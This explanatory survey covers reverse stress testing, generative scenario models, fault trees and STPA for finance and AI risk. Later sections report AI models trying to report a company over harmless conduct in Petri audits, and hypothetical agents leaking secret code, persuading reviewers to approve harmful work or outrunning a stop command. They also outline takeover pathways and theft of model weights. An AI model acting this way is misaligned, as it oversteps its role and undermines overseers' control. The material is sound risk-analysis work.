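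### How the generators work

The main types of generative model all turn random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, into scenarios. They differ in how they learn to make those scenarios realistic.

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks. The generator produces scenarios, and the discriminator estimates whether a given scenario is real or generated. Training improves both in turn, ideally until the discriminator does no better than guessing.

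In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses each past observation into a few numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the observation from them. The encoder gives each number a mean and a spread instead of a single value. To create a scenario, the program draws new values for these numbers and passes them through the decoder. *Machine Learning Based Stress Testing Framework for Indian Financial Market Portfolios* (2025) generates stressed returns this way.

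A normalising flow reversibly transforms random numbers into data, so it can compute a probability density for any scenario. An analyst needs this density to find the most likely failure. A flow can also take extra inputs so that its scenarios fit stated conditions, as in *Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023).

A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise to real data in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, while a network learns to predict the added noise. To create a scenario, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts.

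### Tests on market data

*Diffusion Generative Models Meet Compressed Sensing, with Applications to Imaging and Finance* (2025) reduced 126 American economic series to six components, which captured over 90% of their variation. It trained a diffusion model on these components and used regression to convert the model's output into returns on the shares of ten large companies. The bad outcomes it generated for three portfolios were close to those in the real data. This check is useful but concerns losses of a size that had already occurred. The scenarios would also omit any danger confined to the discarded variation.

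Other tests check estimates of value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with a stated probability. If the probability is 5%, losses should exceed the estimate about 5% of the time. In *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026), losses exceeded a standard statistical model's estimate 14.8% of the time, so the model understated the risk. Generators that took current market conditions as an input did better than one that ignored them.

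A generator can describe each market well and still produce wrong loss estimates for a portfolio whose losses depend on the order of price movements. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) therefore checks generated data against 65 trading strategies, including trend-following and reversal strategies. But success on losses with a 5% probability, or one in 20, is weak evidence of success on a failure as rare as the example bank's, which happens one year in 740.

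### Too few failures to learn from

A learned generator has the least data where failures occur. If the example bank had 50 years of annual records, the chance that they included a year bad enough to ruin the bank would be about one in 15. For years worse than any on record, the generator's output depends mostly on how the designer built the network.

A generative model may produce variations on known crises. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) trains an investment program on synthetic crashes patterned on 2007–2009, 2020–2021 and 2025. The tariff crisis of 2025 helped shape the training data, so it is a poor example of the surprises this training is meant to prepare the program for. One of Sparviero and Viola's methods has the same limit, because its central scenario is the average of past days on which the chosen market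 moved by roughly the required amount. No other market in that scenario can fall further than it did on the worst of those days.

Generators can also make extreme events too mild. Suppose a network multiplies normally distributed noise by a fixed factor. The loss it exceeds once in a million draws is then only about 1.5 times the loss it exceeds once in 1,000. If real losses follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, the ratio is about 16. A more complicated network can come closer to the power law over some range, but if there is a limit to how sharply it can stretch its input, its losses will still be too small at sufficiently rare extremes.

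A designer can remove the limit on stretching or start with noise that has heavier tails, and *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) describes these remedies as complementary. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) develops normalising flows for heavy-tailed data and tests them on S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2025, keeping the last fifth of the period out of the training data. This is a fairer test than a random split, which would let the model train on days from the same crises it later has to predict.

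### Extrapolating from moderately bad events

A more ambitious approach uses the mathematics of extreme events to extrapolate beyond the data. *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) separates each bad event into its size and its direction, meaning which risk factors are large together. A generative model learns the directions from moderately bad events, which are fairly common, and a power law supplies the sizes.

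They tested the method on a simulated network of 20 insurers exposed to ten sources of loss. Each training sample had 1,000 observations, and a diffusion model learned the directions from the 100 largest. The target event, in which all 20 insurers suffered heavy losses at once, had a probability of 0.5%, so a sample would contain only about five examples. For each method, they estimated how bad each insurer's losses could get during the event and recorded the largest error among the 20.

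| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model with a power law | 15% |
| The few matching past observations | 25% |
| A standard heavy-tailed model (t-copula) | 47% |

The t-copula did worst even though it allows for heavy tails, probably because it assumes a symmetry in how the risk factors move together that the simulated data lacked. All three methods estimated the concentration of losses among the insurers to within about 1%, so the choice of method mainly affected the estimated size of the losses.

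The test data followed a power law by design, and the directions barely changed as events became more severe. Real data may not have these properties. The result also depends on the exponent. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 is about 16 times as large as one with a probability of one in ten if the exponent is 2.5, and about 32 times as large if it is 2. Gupta and Deo prove that the method becomes accurate as the amount of data grows, but a bank's historical data are limited.

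Like Deo's earlier method of stretching past observations, this one can make known dangers more severe but can't add a new one.

### Constraints and simulators

A designer can build rules into the generator so that it can't produce impossible scenarios. *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) includes a model of interest rates in which no combination of bonds offers a riskless profit. This rules out nonsensical sets of rates, but a scenario can satisfy the rule and still be very improbable.

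A generated scenario may look terrible without causing failure. Running each scenario through a simulator of the firm catches this, but it doesn't show whether the scenario could happen. The example bank's loss formula, for instance, can instantly confirm that a scenario costs 15 billion, however implausible the scenario is.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models have learned from accounts of wars, bank runs and epidemics that aren't in tables of share returns, so they might suggest causes that other generators can't. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) tested this with 2,420 scenarios for the G7 economies. Two language models, GPT-5.6-luna and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, received a country's economic forecast and one of 30 crisis themes, sometimes with recent headlines. They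 returned a story, a list of vulnerable industries, and figures for growth, inflation and interest rates.

A separate program turned the figures into shocks by subtracting the official forecast. If the forecast is growth of 2% and the language model writes a contraction of 2%, the shock is four percentage points. The program cut share prices by 3.5% for each point of lost growth, or 14% in this example, and calculated the loss on a portfolio of shares, bonds and gold. This is a forward stress test, but an analyst could make it a reverse one by keeping only the scenarios that reach a failure point.

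The severity of the scenarios came mostly from the instructions. These included a suggested range of growth losses for each theme, and GPT-5.6-luna's averages were within 0.2 points of the middle of the range, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. Without the ranges, its average shock fell from 3.85 points to 2.20. The ten most damaging scenarios all came from one theme, a currency and funding crisis in emerging markets, so the search would have missed them if the designer had left that theme out.

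The stories and the numbers often didn't match either. A separate program rated how severe each story sounded, and its ratings correlated only weakly with the loss of growth. This could mislead a board that debates the story while the capital plan uses the number. The ratings may be unreliable, though, since nobody had checked the program against experts. In 90% of cases, the change Llama-3.1-8B stated also contradicted its own figures.

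The average scenario caused losses close to those of the 2008 crisis, but this resemblance depends on Soleimani's assumption that shares fall by 3.5% for each point of lost growth. If they fall by 2% instead, the scenarios are much milder than 2008, and at 5% they are much worse.

The study had no expert ratings, so it can't show whether the scenarios are plausible or whether expert review would improve them. Experts may also disagree. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) found that expert annotators extracted notably different narratives from newspaper articles. A bank that relies on expert review should probably ask several people and record where they differ.

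The lists of vulnerable industries were more stable. GPT-5.6-luna produced the same top ten in a second run, even though 43% of the scenario titles changed. Soleimani concludes that people should set the severity and use language models to work out how a crisis might unfold and whom it would hurt. That seems right, although a list that stays the same across runs can still be wrong.

### Searching AI models for unwanted behaviour

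Researchers also run this kind of search on AI models themselves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that reverse stress testing suits AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) because nobody can list their dangerous situations in advance. Here the failure point is an unwanted behaviour, such as inventing a fact, and the scenario is a conversation or task that produces it.

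Unlike a bank, which can't cause a recession to see what happens, an evaluator can give the actual AI model a proposed situation and observe its response. A generator that proposes unrealistic situations therefore wastes effort but doesn't produce false failures, as long as the evaluator judges the responses correctly.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to start from a chosen behaviour and propose inputs that would lead to it. These investigators induced hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, at a rate of 85%. That figure is the success rate of a deliberate search, not the rate at which ordinary users would see hallucinations.

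Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an automated auditor called Petri in 2025. Petri converses with an AI model, simulating its users and tools, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic used it to test 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report a company for supposed wrongdoing even when its conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Tests limited to serious crimes would have missed this. But the situations were artificial, and a model might behave differently with real users.

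### From small tests to large deployments

A search can show that a failure is possible, but a developer also needs to know how often it will happen. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to list possible harms before answering, as in a premortem. They then placed the models in a simulated company, where each faced conflicting goals or a threat to its autonomy. None took a harmful action in 100 trials, and the result was the same in all five repetitions.

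Zero harmful actions in 100 trials leaves a 95% upper bound of 3% on the rate of harmful actions. Even if all 500 trials were independent, the bound would be about 0.6%, which allows up to 6,000 harmful actions in a million similar situations. Models trained similarly but without the lists of harms acted harmfully in 1% or 2% of trials, so 100 trials are too few to distinguish the two kinds of training with confidence.

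*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, estimates the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, which gives more information from a small test than recording only whether the behaviour occurs. An evaluator can often calculate this probability from the probabilities the AI model assigns to each word, even when the behaviour is too rare to observe. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they could extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample to larger sets.

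In their method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. Suppose that it halves each time:

| Number of different queries | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 148 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 3.5 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing the behaviour, but a million queries would produce it about four times. If the pattern continues, the first two rows are enough to forecast the rest.

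Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast unwanted behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. This is better evidence than exists for most financial generators, because the researchers could run the larger set of queries and check the forecasts. The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. If a product attracts a new group of users, or if people share the queries that work, the behaviour could become far more common than forecast.

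## Fault trees that start from a catastrophe

The searches described so far need something to run, such as a simulator of a bank or an AI model that an evaluator can question. Engineers who study disasters such as nuclear meltdowns cannot trigger them repeatedly to find the causes, so they reason backward by logic, using a diagram called a fault tree. The failure, called the top event, is at the top of the tree, and the combinations of causes that would produce it branch out below.

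According to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 and Boeing then formalised it for aerospace. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use it on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branch forward according to which safety systems then work. Fault trees correspond roughly to reverse stress tests, and event trees to forward ones.

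The nuclear industry took up these calculations more widely after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then published the standard manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from calculating such risks until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

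### Building a tree for an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer has a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass harm, and the developer prohibits this use. An analyst would build a fault tree in four steps:

1. State the top event. Here it is that, within a year, a group able to cause mass harm obtains the prohibited help from this model.
2. Ask what would be immediately sufficient for it. Either the developer's own service gives the group the help, or the group runs a stolen copy of the model.
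3. Join the causes with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.
4. Repeat the question for each cause, and stop at basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down any further.

The word "immediately" matters in the second step because an analyst who jumped straight from the top event to a distant cause, such as a bribed employee, could easily overlook the other routes in between.

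The developer has three safeguards on its service. The model refuses dangerous requests, an output filter blocks dangerous answers, and account monitoring detects suspicious users and shuts them out. The service gives the group the help only if all three fail. To run a copy, the group needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The finished tree is:

- **Top event:** the group obtains the prohibited help (OR)
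  - The developer's service provides it (AND)
    - Refusal fails
    - The output filter fails
    - Account monitoring fails
  - Someone steals the weights for the group

The analyst could divide the theft further into a break-in by hackers and a leak by an employee. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want a probability to continue down to failures for which data are obtainable. They also stress the outer boundary of the system. This tree covers one developer, so it leaves out the possibility that the group gets the same help from a competitor's model.

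### From the tree to a probability

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. Each of the four basic events can happen or not, which makes 16 combinations. The nine that cause the top event are the tree's failure set. Eight of them include the theft, and the ninth is the failure of all three safeguards without a theft.

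The analyst can reduce them to minimal cut sets by writing the tree as a formula:

top event = (refusal fails AND filter fails AND monitoring fails) OR weights stolen

A theft combined with a filter failure is a cut set, but the theft is enough on its own, so the analyst removes the combination. The two minimal cut sets that remain are the theft alone and the three safeguard failures together. Analysts need software for larger trees, because 30 basic events have more than a billion combinations.

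Suppose, using invented numbers, that each safeguard has a 0.1 probability of failing against the group during the year and the theft has a probability of 0.002. If the events are independent, the probability that all three safeguards fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Refusal, filter and monitoring all fail | 0.001 |
| Weights stolen | 0.002 |
| Either | about 0.003 |

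The exact total is 0.001 + 0.002 − (0.001 × 0.002) = 0.002998, because addition alone counts the cases in which both happen twice over. The correction is negligible here but matters when failures are common. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives a small tree in which a drone crashes into someone because of a damaged rotor, a miscalculation or lost messages, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. These add up to 1.4, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the events are independent, the correct total is 1 − (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.88.

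In the AI example, theft contributes twice as much to the total as the failure of the three safeguards. A fourth safeguard that also failed one time in ten would lower the total from 0.003 to 0.0021, while halving the probability of theft would lower it to 0.002. Even perfect safeguards on the service would leave the 0.002 from theft, so a developer that spent its whole safety budget on refusals and filters would not reduce the larger risk.

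This conclusion depends on the safeguards failing independently. Common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several safeguards, could make the 0.001 far too low. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified.

### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a tree with a much larger top event in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. In their tree, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect gains the power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe, such as human extinction. Six conditions must all hold:

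- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI able to start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Because an AND gate joins the conditions, preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. However, nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible, and some researchers doubt that anyone could deter an AI that powerful.

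The choice of top event also shapes the tree. Barrett and Baum assumed that humanity's loss of control to an AI was not a catastrophe in itself, a position they called contestable. If an analyst counted it as one, the last three conditions would no longer be necessary, and the cut sets would be shorter. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an example bow-tie diagram with loss of control as the critical event at the centre, a fault tree of its causes on one side and an event tree of its consequences on the other.

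Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure of the logic. For example, they listed four kinds of measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, such as goals that stay stable. They couldn't tell whether any one of these would be enough to make its goals safe or all four were necessary, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?".

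Whether safety requires one working measure or all four could matter more than any probability in the tree. Suppose each measure has an independent 0.1 probability of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety is lost only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.0001. If all four are needed, safety is lost when any of them fails, which has a probability of about 0.34. Better data on the individual measures would not show which figure is right.

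The tree is now mainly of historical interest. It predates today's language models and has a branch for AI made by scanning and emulating a human brain. But the uncertainty about gates remains, because researchers still disagree about which safety measures would be enough.

### Putting numbers on AI risks

More recent work does produce numbers, though it mostly departs from the classical fault tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has no single top event. Assessors consider many possible harms to society, tracing causes forward from an AI system's capabilities and backward from each harm. The results go into a report card covering all the risks assessed.

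The assessors set the numbers by judgement, informed by tests and reference examples. Because records of past catastrophes are scarce or don't exist, the assessors give likelihood and severity each as a range, such as an order of magnitude, rather than a precise figure.

Ranges this wide can change the conclusion as well as the total. Suppose the developer in the example knows only that each safeguard's failure probability is between 0.03 and 0.3 and the probability of theft is between 0.0006 and 0.006.

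| | All safeguards fail | Weights stolen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate at its lowest | 0.000027 | 0.0006 | about 0.0006 |
| Every estimate at its highest | 0.027 | 0.006 | about 0.033 |

The total varies by a factor of about 50. In the low case almost all the risk comes from theft, but in the high case the safeguards contribute more than four times as much as theft. The developer would need narrower estimates to know where to spend its money.

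Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A successful attack plays the part of a top event, but the final output is the expected economic damage per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They decided against attack trees, the computer security equivalent of fault trees, because a detailed tree describes one particular network, for which data are sparse, and needs more expert estimates than anyone could realistically collect. Their models instead divide an attack into broad steps, such as gaining access and stealing data, and an attacker must succeed at every step in the model.

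When an attack has many steps, a modest improvement at each can greatly increase its chance of success. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success once the previous one has succeeded. The attack then succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises each probability to 0.6, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 million of damage, expected annual damage rises from about $31 million to $78 million.

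Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE gate, which ordinary fault trees lack, when an attacker has time to try only one of the available techniques. Suppose two techniques have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. An OR gate gives a combined probability of 0.65, assuming independence and that the attacker can try both. If the attacker can try only one, the probability of success can't exceed 0.5.

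The numbers for attacks without AI come from past incidents and published data, and an expert reviewed them. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on small businesses. They estimated how each part of the attack would change if an AI system could solve increasingly difficult test problems. To cover all nine models, the researchers also used estimates from a language model playing five different experts.

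For the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed much more, with the language model's up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published them anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which seems sensible.

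*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same approach in general form, for use on biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. Cyberattacks leave records, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that there is no comparable database for biological attacks, so experts must reason about attacks that have not happened. Multiplying their estimates for each stage gives a number whose accuracy depends entirely on their judgement.

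### Causes missing from the tree

The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* warns that a fault tree does not include every possible cause of its top event, because it covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. The example omits the possibility that an employee gives the group an account without safeguards. If this has a probability of 0.005, the tree is missing the largest risk, and the true total is about 0.008 instead of 0.003.

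Analysts can reasonably aim to list every cause of failure for a machine with a parts list, but this is harder for AI models because engineers can't divide them into components with known functions and failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Barrett and Baum dealt with missing causes by adding catch-all branches, such as "other failure". These show that the list may be incomplete, but nobody can estimate the probability of causes they haven't identified.

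Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a developer compare two safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. A list of cut sets without probabilities is also incomplete, but each one is still a real route to the catastrophe if the tree's logic is right. The developer can act on these routes as long as it doesn't claim there are no others.

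### Partial failures and repeated attempts

In a standard fault tree, each basic event either happens or doesn't, but real safeguards can fail partly. The group might obtain half of the instructions it needs, or piece together the answers to a series of innocent-looking questions. In the second case, the filter may have classified every answer correctly, so it is unclear whether it failed. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) explains that accidents of this sort arise from unsafe interactions rather than broken components. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis designed for them.

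Murray and colleagues make the same simplification to keep the number of estimates manageable. In their models an attacker either completes a step or fails at it, so stealing some of the data doesn't count as partial success.

Careful wording solves part of the problem. "The filter fails" is vague, but "the filter lets through enough information to complete the weapon" is true or false. The wording must also specify a period. If each of three safeguards fails independently in one of ten attempts, all three fail together in one of 1,000. A group that made 1,000 independent attempts in a year would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that measured failure rates per attempt and used them in a tree for the whole year would estimate the risk at 0.1% instead of 63%.

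An unweighted list of cut sets also needs clear definitions, but it avoids this confusion of rates because the three safeguards form a cut set whether the group tries once or 1,000 times.

### Order and feedback

The gates in a standard fault tree do not represent timing. Suppose account monitoring works but takes a day to shut out a suspicious user, and the group gets its answer within an hour. Monitoring has not failed in the ordinary sense, but it acts too late to stop the group. The real cut set is then the failure of refusal and the filter, with a probability of 0.01, and the total probability rises from 0.003 to about 0.012. Ignoring timing would therefore make both the list of cut sets and the probability wrong.

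The analyst can correct it by redefining the basic event as "monitoring doesn't stop the group before it gets the answer". When the order of failures matters, engineers use dynamic fault trees, which have gates for timing. *Risk Structures* (2019) explains that these trees produce minimal sequences of events instead of minimal sets.

Standard trees also can't represent one failure cancelling another. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes that because these trees contain no negation, adding more failures to a cut set always gives another cut set. This isn't always true of an AI service. If the whole service goes down, the group can't use it, even if every safeguard has failed. Ignoring such cancellations usually makes the estimate too high, so this error is less worrying.

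Feedback is a more serious problem. A standard fault tree has no loops, but a developer that discovers an attack may strengthen its filter, and the attackers may then change their method. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a simple insurance model in which harmful AI events arrive at random and each causes a random loss. In the model's basic form, past events don't affect the rate of future ones, but a first disaster would probably change how developers, governments and other attackers behave.

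Even an accurate list of cut sets describes a system only as it was when analyzed. Vesely and colleagues write that any change in design creates a new system that needs its own analysis. For a reactor, this might mean a new tree every few years. An AI developer might change its model or filters every few weeks, and each change could add a cut set.

### Failure rates for software and people

The 0.1 and 0.002 in the example have a different basis from the failure rates of pumps and valves. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate by observing thousands of similar pumps and counting how many break. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, and a program with a bug will usually fail the same way every time it receives the same input. Its failure rate is how often users supply an input that triggers the bug.

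Language models are a little more like pumps, because they choose their words partly at random and can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) uses this to define a safety score for AI agents, the probability that an agent operates safely under a given condition. The condition is essential because a refusal rate measured on ordinary users is a poor guide to how a model would respond to a determined group.

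The probability of a deliberate human choice is harder still to estimate. Engineers estimate how often an operator will misread a dial or skip a step, because these slips are accidental and recur in similar work. But stealing a model's weights is a decision, and its probability depends on who wants the weights and what they know about the developer's security. It may also change when the developer changes its defences.

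No one can check the total against experience either. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and that waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models. They suggest testing how much the result changes when the inputs change. This shows which estimates affect the result most, though a stable result isn't necessarily correct.

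Analysts can list cut sets without knowing failure rates or assuming that failures are independent, but they then have no sound way to rank them. They sometimes start with the smallest, because a one-event cut set can cause the catastrophe without anything else going wrong. In the example, this rule picks out theft, which is also the more probable route. But if the probability of theft were 0.0001, the failure of all three safeguards would contribute ten times as much risk as theft, and a developer following the rule would start with the wrong problem.

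A developer can at least test parts of the list. It could replace the dangerous information with a harmless substitute, switch off refusal and the filter, and see whether monitoring alone stops a tester in time. If monitoring fails, the AND gate is wrong, and the developer has found a shorter route to the top event without estimating any probabilities.

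## Hazard analysis that starts from losses

In the AI developer's fault tree, account monitoring could work as designed and still shut out a suspicious user too late. An analyst who lists only failures can easily miss a danger like this. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis designed for such dangers. It starts from unacceptable losses and looks for ways that control over a system could be unsafe, whether or not any part breaks. It grew out of a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and the usual guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

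One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to turn off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors gave brief false signals whenever the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software treated the signals as a landing and turned off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though the sensors and the software both worked as their designers intended.

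In another example, disabled rental cars blocked car ferries in Washington State. The cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as cars on a ferry do. Leveson's theory is that such accidents happen because nothing adequately controls how the parts behave together, and that broken parts are only one of several causes of accidents.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

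STPA has four steps, and the first is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. If a company releases an AI agent that orders medicines for hospitals, for example, one loss would be harm to patients. The losses play the same role as the failure point in a reverse stress test.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The example has two:

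- **H1:** The agent's wrong orders go uncorrected.
- **H2:** Hospitals can't order the medicines they need.

The distinction between hazards and losses matters because the company has more control over its hazards. A wrong order might harm a patient only if the hospital has also run out of the right medicine, and the company can control what its agent orders but not what the hospital has in stock.

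A constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent a hazard, and the analyst usually writes it by reversing the hazard. Here, someone must correct wrong orders before they affect patients, and hospitals must always have a way to place orders. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, such as a second AI model that checks every order, because the analyst may then overlook a better one.

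### Drawing the control structure

The second step is to draw who controls what. A control action is a command or decision that a controller uses to direct something below it. Feedback is the information that comes back up. For the medicine agent, the structure might be:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Board | Sets rules, demands changes | Incident notices |
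| Board | Safety and deployment teams | Sets policy and budgets | Quarterly summaries |
| Safety team | Deployment team | Approves releases and withdrawals | Incident reports |
| Deployment team | Model | Releases, updates and withdraws the model | Dashboard, weekly summary of complaints |
| Users (hospital pharmacists) | Model | Give instructions, cancel orders | Order confirmations |
| Model | Medicine orders | Places orders | Stock levels, delivery records |

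The structure shows only that a channel exists, without assuming that anyone obeys a command or that a report is accurate. Drawing it can still reveal a problem. The pharmacists see the wrong medicines arrive but can't withdraw the model. The deployment team, which can withdraw it, doesn't see the deliveries.

### Four ways to withdraw a model unsafely

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. For the deployment team's action "withdraw the model", this produces:

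| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The team doesn't withdraw the model while it is placing wrong orders | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The team withdraws a working model when hospitals have no other way to order | H2 |
| Wrong timing or order | The team withdraws the model several days after the wrong orders begin | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The team ends the withdrawal before engineers have fixed the fault | H1 |

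Each entry includes the circumstances because they determine whether withdrawing a model is safe. A type can produce more than one entry. Withdrawing the model before telling hospitals to order by telephone is an error of sequence, keeping it out of service long after the repair is an error of duration, and both lead to H2.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. A pharmacist may well notice a wrong delivery, but analysts using STPA consider the worst case, in which nobody does. In a fault tree, the pharmacist's check would go under an AND gate and lower the estimated probability of harm.

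### Tracing a late withdrawal to a report

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The analyst works backward from the action, such as the late withdrawal.

The deployment team would act sooner if it knew about the wrong orders, so the analyst examines what the team believes and why. In STPA, a controller's beliefs about what it controls are its process model. Suppose the team believes the agent is working properly because the dashboard shows that it completes 99% of orders. The figure is accurate but misleading, because an order for the wrong medicine also counts as completed. Hospitals complain to customer support, which passes them on in a summary every Thursday evening.

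If the fault starts on Monday morning and causes 100 wrong orders a day, the team learns of it after 400 wrong orders. The safety team then takes a day to approve the withdrawal, which brings the total to 500. Instant approval would reduce the total to 400, but a daily summary of complaints would reduce it to 200. Faster reporting would therefore prevent more wrong orders than faster approval.

No component fails in this scenario. The dashboard counts what its designers set it to count, and customer support sends its summary on time. The analyst can turn the scenario into a requirement, for instance that the deployment team must learn of wrong orders within a few hours.

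The analyst also has to consider correct commands that don't take effect. For example, the team might withdraw the model promptly while a software supplier keeps running its own copy for some of the hospitals.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Most published applications of STPA to AI come from researchers outside the companies that build the systems, though some have worked closely with developers. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the insulin program, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with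 15.

Auditors who test only the sepsis model might find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, but a doctor who misunderstands an alert could still order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis. The doctor's role also depends on the hospital's rules. The alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if they must follow it, the model in effect controls them.

Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of hazards across the three systems. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no way to tell that group about problems. Rismani and colleagues also included losses that safety engineers don't usually consider, such as patients' privacy and artists' creativity. They argue that audits of single components would miss the hazards they found, but they didn't run such audits for comparison.

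In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) for this setting. Mylius started with 18 hazards and traced one of them to its causes.

Some of these causes were organisational. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. Another was technical. A command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and no feedback reveals the failure. In a third scenario, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve harmful work.

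Mylius concludes that addressing these causes would strengthen the safety case. His analysis is only modest evidence for STPA, because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and he did not have a second team search the same system by another method. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) also describe a late stop command in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to model a generic AI company whose engineers work with a coding agent. In one unsafe control action they identify, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. Possible causes include a slow decision procedure and a warning delayed in a queue.

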